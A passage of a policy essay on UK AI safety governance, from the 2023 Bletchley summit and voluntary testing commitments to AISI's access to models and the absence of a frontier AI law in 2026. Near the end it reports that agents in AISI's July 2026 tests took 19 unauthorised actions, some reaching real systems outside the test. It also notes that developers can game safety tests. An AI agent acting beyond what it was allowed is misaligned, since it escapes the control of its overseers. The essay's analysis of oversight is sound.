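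The best evidence that outsiders had any influence also comes from the preparations. According to Birtwistle, feedback over the summer had led the government to widen the agenda. This makes a formal role in setting policy, which he and Davies only suggested, look more valuable than an invitation to the summit, although most of the public argument was about invitations.

### Later summits

Civil society was in much the same position at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit programme* again refers to "select" leaders from industry, academia and civil society. The AI Fringe returned for half a day that June, and Resham Kotecha of the Open Data Institute, which had signed the 2023 open letter, said that outside groups still had to organise themselves to get civil society's views across.

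The Paris summit of February 2025 was much larger, with participants from more than 100 countries, and its closing statement listed civil society among them. In February 2026 India became the first country in the Global South to host a summit in the series. These changes addressed part of the criticism of Bletchley, though it is unclear whether unions, consumer groups or affected communities had any more say in what governments agreed at either summit.

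## The Bletchley Declaration and the companies' voluntary commitments

As delegates gathered at Bletchley, Birtwistle told the Science Media Centre that governments should use the summit to secure "meaningful, detailed commitments from industry" on how companies would mitigate all AI harms, not just those at the frontier. He also wanted governments to hold companies publicly to account for keeping those commitments, and to set out roadmaps to regulation so that companies knew laws were coming.

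### Why promises were only a stopgap

Birtwistle called short-term measures "sticking plasters" but did not oppose them. He wanted governments to strengthen them as soon as possible. Passing a law and setting up a regulator can take years, and companies were going to release new models in the meantime, so a public promise was better than nothing. He did not explain in his statement why promises would not be enough for longer, but his institute later pointed out that if a company changes its mind, nobody can make it hand over a model or delay a release.

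Sunak, by contrast, wanted the government to learn what the models could do, through AISI, before it thought about laws. In his speech of 26 October, which the UK Government published, he called this "a point of principle", because Britain would always have a presumption in favour of innovation. He also had access to protect, since AI companies had already given Britain what he called "privileged access to their models" and he hoped for more. On 2 November he said that "binding requirements" would probably be necessary, but that now was the time to move quickly without laws, according to LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023). So by the end of the summit he and Birtwistle disagreed mainly about timing, and about whether the government should commit to a timetable at all.

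The decade of research that Birtwistle cited only partly answered Sunak's doubts about frontier models. The civil society communique of 1 November, which the Ada Lovelace Institute signed and Birtwistle did not, makes a better and more direct argument. Its signatories wrote that dealing with today's harms was the groundwork for dealing with later ones, because a society that lacks the institutions and powers to deal with current harms will not have them ready for future ones. A government can hire inspectors, give them a right to see a company's documents and decide who pays when something goes wrong without understanding next year's model, but it needs to understand a good deal about the model before it can tell the inspectors when to refuse a release.

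### What governments and companies agreed

The summit produced two main texts, which are easy to confuse because Sunak presented them together.

The UK government published *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) on the first day of the summit. China and the United States agreed to it, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The governments acknowledged that people already used AI in housing, employment, education, health and justice, and that it posed significant risks there. They listed human rights, fairness, accountability, bias mitigation and privacy among the issues that needed attention, called all of them "critically important", and affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing them".

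They then turned to frontier AI, where they saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They were particularly concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They said developers of unusually powerful systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, and encouraged those developers to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The joint agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and to develop policies in each country to deal with them. For bias and the other present-day harms, the governments mostly welcomed work that other international bodies were already doing.

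The second text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is a statement by the British chair about a smaller meeting on 2 November. China was not among the participants, who were:

- **Governments:** Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States
- **Companies:** Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI

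The governments recognised their growing role in making sure that someone other than the developer tested frontier models. These tests should take place before and after release and cover national security, public safety and "significant societal harms". Governments planned to build their own expertise, share results with countries where a model would be used, and work towards common standards. Britain contributed AISI, which was to have its tests ready in time for the models due in 2024.

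Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called this "a landmark agreement" and said that governments and companies would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". That is a generous reading of the statement, which records what the participants recognised, planned and hoped to do but contains no promise by a company to hand over any model. Some companies had made a firmer promise separately. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had committed before the summit to give AISI access to their latest models ahead of release.

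### Birtwistle's tests applied to the two texts

No comment by Birtwistle on either text is known. His criteria can still be applied to them, but the results are not his verdict.

Neither the Declaration nor the testing statement contains the detailed commitments Birtwistle wanted. In the Declaration, governments only encourage companies to be transparent. The testing statement sets no deadline for giving access and no rule for what a company must do if a test finds something dangerous. The Declaration does somewhat better on the range of harms, calling bias and fairness urgent, but no company takes responsibility for them in it. The testing statement covers societal harms, but only those of frontier models.

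Six of the companies gave more detail in safety policies they published in the week before the summit. The government had also published an outline of 42 good practices for frontier developers, and a team that included Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI's future at Cambridge, assessed the six biggest companies against it. He reported the results in the University of Cambridge's *The AI Summit was a promising start*. All six were committed to safety research, but none met every standard, and Meta and Amazon got lower grades than the others. No company had prepared responses to worst-case scenarios, and none allowed outsiders to scrutinise its training data. These are serious gaps, although a perfect score was unlikely given how new the outline was and how quickly the review was done. Even a perfect score would not have covered most of the harms from ordinary AI systems.

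The outcome for public accountability was mixed. Governments said they would share test results with one another when it was safe to do so, but they did not promise to tell the public, and companies would face no penalty for breaking their commitments. However, because the companies had published their policies, the Cambridge team could check them and identify which companies were behind. This provided some public accountability, although it came from researchers rather than the governments Birtwistle had in mind.

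The Declaration does not include the roadmap to regulation. It leaves countries to develop their own policies under their own laws, and calls on them to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach. In fairness, the United States, China and India were never going to agree on a timetable for legislation. Only individual governments could set one, and Sunak, who by then expected binding rules at some point, gave no date.

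### What others made of it

The signatories of the civil society communique wanted enforceable rules rather than voluntary measures. They asked governments to enforce existing laws first, then pass new ones that would require independent testing at every stage of an AI system's development and use, settle legal liability and let regulators impose penalties. They pointed to medicines, cars and aircraft as industries where safety rules had helped innovation. Borrowing Sunak's phrase about companies marking their own homework, they said companies could not be allowed to set it either. They published the communique on 1 November, before the meeting on testing, so they were not judging the testing statement.

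Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, was almost as critical. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration*, he said that governments had agreed principles for cooperation but no roadmap for it. The soft wording, in which developers had a "responsibility" and governments would "encourage" them, suggested to him that governments were continuing with voluntary regulation, which he thought "very likely to be insufficient". He compared the Declaration unfavourably with an executive order that President Biden had just issued, which used existing American law to create binding requirements. Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so a binding measure can also end quickly if one leader can revoke it.

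Ó hÉigeartaigh was more favourable. He told the Science Media Centre that the Declaration was "an important step forward", and he was heartened that countries as different as Kenya, the United States and China had agreed on the risks. He also warned that attention to frontier AI must not detract from work on harms already affecting vulnerable people. In his Cambridge article he wrote that "we cannot rely on voluntary self-regulation", and he called for regulators with the power to intervene at each stage of a model's development, as they do with new medicines. He and Trager differed over how much to expect from a first declaration, but both agreed with Birtwistle on voluntary regulation.

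### Whether the companies let AISI in

The companies had promised early access, but on 17 May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote in *Safety first?* that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the pre-release access it had requested. The institute was repeating recent press reports and did not name the three. When AISI did get access, it could usually send a model questions and read its answers, but not see the data behind the model.

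Later that month the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said it was concerned by suggestions that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release. The MPs asked the next government to name any developer that had refused and to report its reasons. Their request was close to the public accountability that Birtwistle had asked for six months earlier.

AISI's own account from the same month neither confirms nor refutes the reports. In its *Fourth progress report*, AISI said it had more than 30 technical researchers and had tested models in April for cyber, chemical and biological risks, for the strength of their safeguards, and for their ability to act autonomously. Because these models were publicly available, the results were evidence that AISI could run tests, but not that companies were letting it do so before release.

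At the Seoul summit on 21 and 22 May, governments obtained promises that were much more detailed than anything in the Bletchley texts. Sixteen companies, including one from China, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. Each company would define the level of severe risk it considered intolerable, explain how it would stay below that level, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not. But each company chose its own thresholds, and the frameworks were about severe risks, so they did little to meet Birtwistle's request that commitments cover all harms.

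AISI's access then improved. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) says that AISI has partnered successfully with the leading AI companies and has the world's largest team of its kind. In April 2026 AISI had access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call AISI "highly effective" and say that its pre-release tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. It was too pessimistic to conclude in May 2024 that the voluntary system had failed.

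The system still depends on goodwill, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI's access has been under threat. Over four days in July 2026, AISI ran 122 cybersecurity tests on agents powered by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions and that some agents reached real systems outside the test. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The voluntary arrangement allowed AISI to discover the problem, but AISI could only have asked either company to hold back a model in response.

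### The case for compulsory powers

*Safety first?* is the fullest statement of what the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted instead. Birtwistle probably co-wrote it. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* quotes a phrase about tests being easy to manipulate from a 2024 Ada Lovelace Institute text, which it attributes to Davies, Strait and Birtwistle. The same phrase appears in *Safety first?*.

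The institute had spoken to dozens of people who worked on testing AI models, and concluded that tests like AISI's were useful but could not establish that a model was safe. It gave three reasons. A developer can train a model on the test questions or choose favourable tests. Small changes to a model after testing can alter its behaviour unpredictably, so the version AISI examines may differ from the one the public gets. And a test of GPT-4 reveals very little about an app that somebody builds on it.

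The institute therefore wanted AISI to work with sector regulators to test products where people use them. It also wanted Parliament to give AISI and those regulators the power to demand access to models, training data and documentation, and to block a release that looked too dangerous. It compared the existing arrangement to letting a pharmaceutical company set the standards for its own drug trials, with no regulator able to refuse approval. It expected a proper system to cost more than £100 million a year, possibly with a levy on industry to help pay for it.

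If tests of a general model reveal as little about safety as the institute found, a regulator with the power to block models will often have poor grounds for using it. Medicines regulators can refuse a drug with some confidence because they know which disease it is meant to treat and have trial results. The institute's findings also lend some support to Sunak, who doubted that anyone yet knew enough to write good rules. The institute replied that regulators in other industries can insist on better evidence because they control access to the market, so the power has to come first and good tests will follow. That is plausible, but the regulator might spend its early years either approving nearly everything or blocking models on weak evidence. The power to demand access to models is much easier to defend, since AISI needs it to find out anything about them.

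By July 2026 the institute had moved from calling for a stronger AISI to proposing a dedicated AI regulator. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises the institute's 13 July report, in which it called AISI's technical capacity world-class but said AISI's findings were disconnected from any regulatory action. The proposed regulator could compel access for testing, set conditions for a model's release and intervene when harm was discovered. It is unclear whether Birtwistle helped to write the report.

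MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar conclusion in November in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which calls AISI's work "invaluable" but notes that AISI is not a regulator. The committee said that as long as companies cooperate by choice, nobody can be sure that AISI will see a new model before the public does, that developers will report incidents, or that anything will happen if AISI and a company disagree about safety. It identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models and to halt their deployment, and recommended a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

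### British law in late 2026

Britain has no law on the safety of frontier AI, although the Labour opposition promised one on the last evening of the Bletchley summit. LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023) reported that a Labour government would urgently require companies to report before training models above a certain capability and to carry out safety tests under independent oversight. Labour won the general election in July 2024, but nearly two and a half years later it had not put either requirement into law.

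Ministers have also been slow to answer those who want legislation. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single regulator with the power to enforce it. The government's reply was due by 14 November. On 1 December, in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), campaigners complained to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that it had still not appeared.

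Burnham had spoken about AI the day before, with more alarm than Sunak had in 2023. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. He wanted the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" under which developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts could check how developers managed risks. At home, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing. The only bill he promised to pass, on cyber security and resilience, would protect essential services and data centres from attack, and he announced none on frontier models.

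AISI had briefed him on the risks, and its assessment is awkward for the policy of waiting to understand AI before legislating. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. After three years of well-funded research, the government understands the models much better but still cannot say how to make the next ones safe, so ministers may never legislate if they wait until they can.

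The government's main objection is now that Britain might lose access to technology from abroad if it legislated alone. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, made this argument in early December when he rejected calls for compulsory independent testing, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He also argued that frontier development was concentrated in the United States and China. In the summer, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had defended voluntary testing without ruling out a law, eWeek reported.

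This is a stronger argument than Sunak's, because it does not weaken as knowledge improves. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute thought a market of nearly 70 million people gave Britain enough weight to impose access requirements on its own, though it preferred to act with the United States and the EU. A company with a scarce and very valuable model might well decide that the British market was not worth meeting those requirements. But holding back from legislation does not secure access either. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) reports that researchers told MPs in July 2026 that Britain could not rely on continued access to the most advanced systems. Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so such a law could not have been the cause.

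Britain would also no longer be acting alone. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California and New York have passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, though New York's does not take effect until January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them. A British law with similar requirements would give developers little new reason to stay away, but a power to block releases, which the institute wanted most, would carry more of the risk that worries Reynolds.
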